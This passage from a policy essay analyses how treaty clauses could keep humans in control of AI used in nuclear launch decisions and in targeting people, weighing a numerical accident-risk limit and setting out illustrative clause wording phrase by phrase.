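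AI agents make lists of banned roles harder to enforce. Shanahan expects enforcing prohibitions on agents to be far harder than directing them towards specific tasks. A list of permitted tasks would therefore probably work better for agents than a list of forbidden ones.

### The case for a risk limit

Saltini and Pan argue in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (War on the Rocks, 2024) that countries should agree on a measurable goal, such as keeping the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000 per year, and choose their own designs for meeting it. They prefer this to choosing between a narrow and a wide line. In their view, a promise to keep a human in the loop creates a false sense of security because it doesn't specify how likely an accident is.

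The proposed limit on accidental launches is modelled on civil nuclear power. American regulators used to prescribe safety features, such as backup systems for particular accidents. A 1975 study began to calculate the probability of whole sequences of failures, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led the regulator to expand this work. By 1986 it had set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million years of reactor operation. The proposed launch limit is ten times stricter than that benchmark.

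The regulator explains the approach with a skydiving example, in which a rule would require the parachute to open above 5,000 feet but would not specify a ripcord or an automatic device. A nuclear rule of this kind would also be technology-neutral, so it could apply equally to a country that uses frontier AI and to one that still uses floppy disks.

To estimate the risk, Saltini and Pan suggest an event tree, a diagram that starts with one failure and branches at each safeguard. In their example, an AI system produces false data about a threat. Backup systems may correct the data, or operators may catch the error by checking the original readings from the warning sensors. If both safeguards fail, the false data becomes the basis for strike recommendations.

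As a hypothetical example, suppose the AI produces a convincing false attack once in 20 years, backup systems miss 1 in 100 of these, operators miss 1 in 100 of the rest, and leaders launch in 1 in 100 of the cases that reach them. Multiplying these rates gives a risk of 1 in 20 million per year, which is below the limit. If the backup runs on the same AI model and misses half of the errors, the risk rises to 1 in 400,000 per year, 25 times the limit. An advantage of the proposal is that it separates these two designs, since an ordinary promise of human control would not distinguish between them.

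The weakness is that nobody knows the actual probabilities. Suppose nine countries had each kept nuclear weapons for 80 years without an accidental launch. Those 720 country-years would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a yearly risk above about 1 in 240 per country. The proposed limit is more than 40,000 times stricter than this record could confirm. The rest of the evidence would have to come from the event tree, in which the probability that a president would believe a false warning is a guess.

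Saltini and Pan acknowledge that such calculations are weak on human behaviour, organisations and safety culture, which is partly why reactor regulators kept some prescriptive rules and several layers of protection. They also accept that countries may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile, because it would show that promises of human control are inadequate.

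That is a good reason to do the calculations, but a weaker reason to put the number in a treaty. A government that wanted to keep a dangerous system could adjust a few guesses until the result fell below the limit. Event trees would be more useful for comparing designs, since the first example shows that a shared model is dangerous even if the example's figures are only roughly right.

A drafter who did want a numerical limit would also have to decide whether it applied to each country separately or to all of them combined. If it applied separately, nine countries at the limit would have a combined risk of about 1 in 1.1 million per year. The drafter would also have to define "accidental launch" to include a launch that a president deliberately ordered because of a false warning. Otherwise the limit would not cover the accident that upstream AI is most likely to cause.

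### A combined clause for nuclear use

Each technique fails in at least one way, but some of the failures are different, so a combined clause can cover more of them. The following one is an illustration:

> No AI system, alone or linked with others, may order or recommend the use of a nuclear weapon, or select a target for it. No person may order such use in response to a warning of attack unless an officer with authority to reject the warning has confirmed it. The officer must do so before seeing any AI assessment, using sensor readings that no AI system has filtered or interpreted. Whoever gives the order must know which information and options came from AI, and must have the option of waiting.

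The phrases work as follows.

- "No AI system" needs a definition. The Federation of American Scientists says the United States already uses "classic AI", which follows programmed rules, to combine warning data. Shanahan sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. They may simply be using the term differently. This clause would define AI as software that learns its behaviour from data, so it would not cover an alarm with a preset threshold.
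- "Alone or linked with others" prevents splitting. If three programs together produce a ranked list of targets, the clause treats them as one system.
- "Order" is the narrow line. Software may still compose the launch message after a person has decided.
- "Recommend it" covers any output that presents nuclear use as better than another response, whether through words, ranking or colour. The definition has to say this, or developers could relabel the output as information.
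- "Select a target for it" keeps AI out of both prepared war plans and adaptive targeting. Software may still calculate a missile's flight path to a target that a person has chosen.
- "In response to a warning of attack" limits the second sentence to launches on warning. A president could still retaliate after a nuclear weapon had exploded, without waiting for an officer to confirm the warning.
- "An officer with authority to reject the warning" protects the job that Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. A person who can only forward a warning does not count.
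- "Before seeing any AI assessment" reduces anchoring. An AI detector may alert the officer to look at the sensors, but may not first supply a cause or a probability.
- "Sensor readings that no AI system has filtered or interpreted" creates the separate channel. Conventional software may turn the readings into a picture that the officer can understand.
- "Must know which information and options came from AI" extends Shanahan's disclosure proposal from generative AI to all AI.
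- "Must have the option of waiting" prevents a list of options from containing only strikes.

The clause allows AI to detect launches, summarise intelligence, assess threats and generate options that do not involve selecting nuclear targets. A government that plans to launch on warning might still reject the second sentence, because the officer might not finish before an attack destroys some of its missiles on the ground. Supporters could answer that a government can wait if it has forces that can survive an attack, such as missile submarines. Better wording will not settle this disagreement about nuclear strategy.

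The clause also does little about a nuclear war that does not start with a warning. Suppose AI-written intelligence briefs convince a president over several weeks that an enemy is preparing to attack, and the president decides to strike first. No officer has to confirm anything, and only the disclosure rule and the option of waiting apply to those briefs. Disclosure may lose its value as AI spreads, because the president would learn little from a label that appears on every page. A rival government would also struggle to check any of this from outside.

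### A combined clause for targeting people

Targeting needs different wording, because officers make many similar decisions and an army can measure how well they check them. This clause is also an illustration:

> No one may carry out a planned attack on a person whom AI systems have identified, rated or proposed as a target unless an officer has examined evidence about that person from at least one source that no AI system has processed, and has recorded a reason for the attack that would stand without the AI output. The officer must be able to see what the systems left out and to refuse without penalty. The officer may not decide on more targets in a shift than tests show officers can check reliably.

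- "Planned attack" leaves out a soldier who returns fire. Without this limit, the clause would demand paperwork in the middle of a gunfight.
- "AI systems" is plural, so an army cannot avoid the clause by dividing the work among several programs.
- "Identified, rated or proposed" covers a recommendation under any label. A score or a coloured box around a person would be enough.
- "Evidence about that person" rules out approving a whole list at once. The officer with 50 nominations would have to examine evidence on each of them.
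- "At least one source that no AI system has processed" could be the original video, a recording or a witness. A second AI summary of the same video would not qualify.
- "A reason for the attack that would stand without the AI output" excludes "the system gave him a high score". A 20-second check that the target is male would also fail.
- "See what the systems left out" gives the officer access to discarded reports about the person, including any that point to a mistake.
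- "Refuse without penalty" removes the career incentive to agree with the machine.
- "More targets in a shift than tests show officers can check reliably" prevents commanders from leaving too little time. Testers could plant wrong targets in exercises and see how the share that officers catch changes with the workload.

The last phrase draws on Saltini and Pan's performance-based approach, which is easier to apply here than to nuclear launches. An exercise can include hundreds of planted errors, so testers can measure how often officers miss them.

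Su and colleagues summarise a 2024 UN report in which states listed what operators of autonomous weapons need to be able to do. The list includes limiting an attack's duration and area, changing its objectives and interrupting the system. The sample clause covers only the choice of target, so an army would need separate rules for these controls.

Commanders may object that the checks would slow a war. At the Iran campaign's pace of roughly 340 targets a day, half-hour checks would have needed about 21 officers on eight-hour shifts, even if every target had been a person. A large army could spare that many, but the delay is a more serious problem because a target can move in half an hour.

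Other objections would remain. Officers could write the same stock reason for every target, which would make their approval nominal again. An intercepted call may be useless to an officer who doesn't speak the language, and an AI translation would count as processing, so the army would need human translators. A commander could call a planned attack urgent to avoid the clause. Somebody would also have to decide how many errors a check can miss and still count as "reliable".

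The clause also applies only to attacks on people. The school at Minab was on the target list as a military building, so the clause would not have required anyone to record a reason for attacking the children inside. A drafter could extend the clause to buildings, but an officer would then have to examine far more targets. Even then, a source that no AI has processed can be out of date, as the military's own data on the school was.
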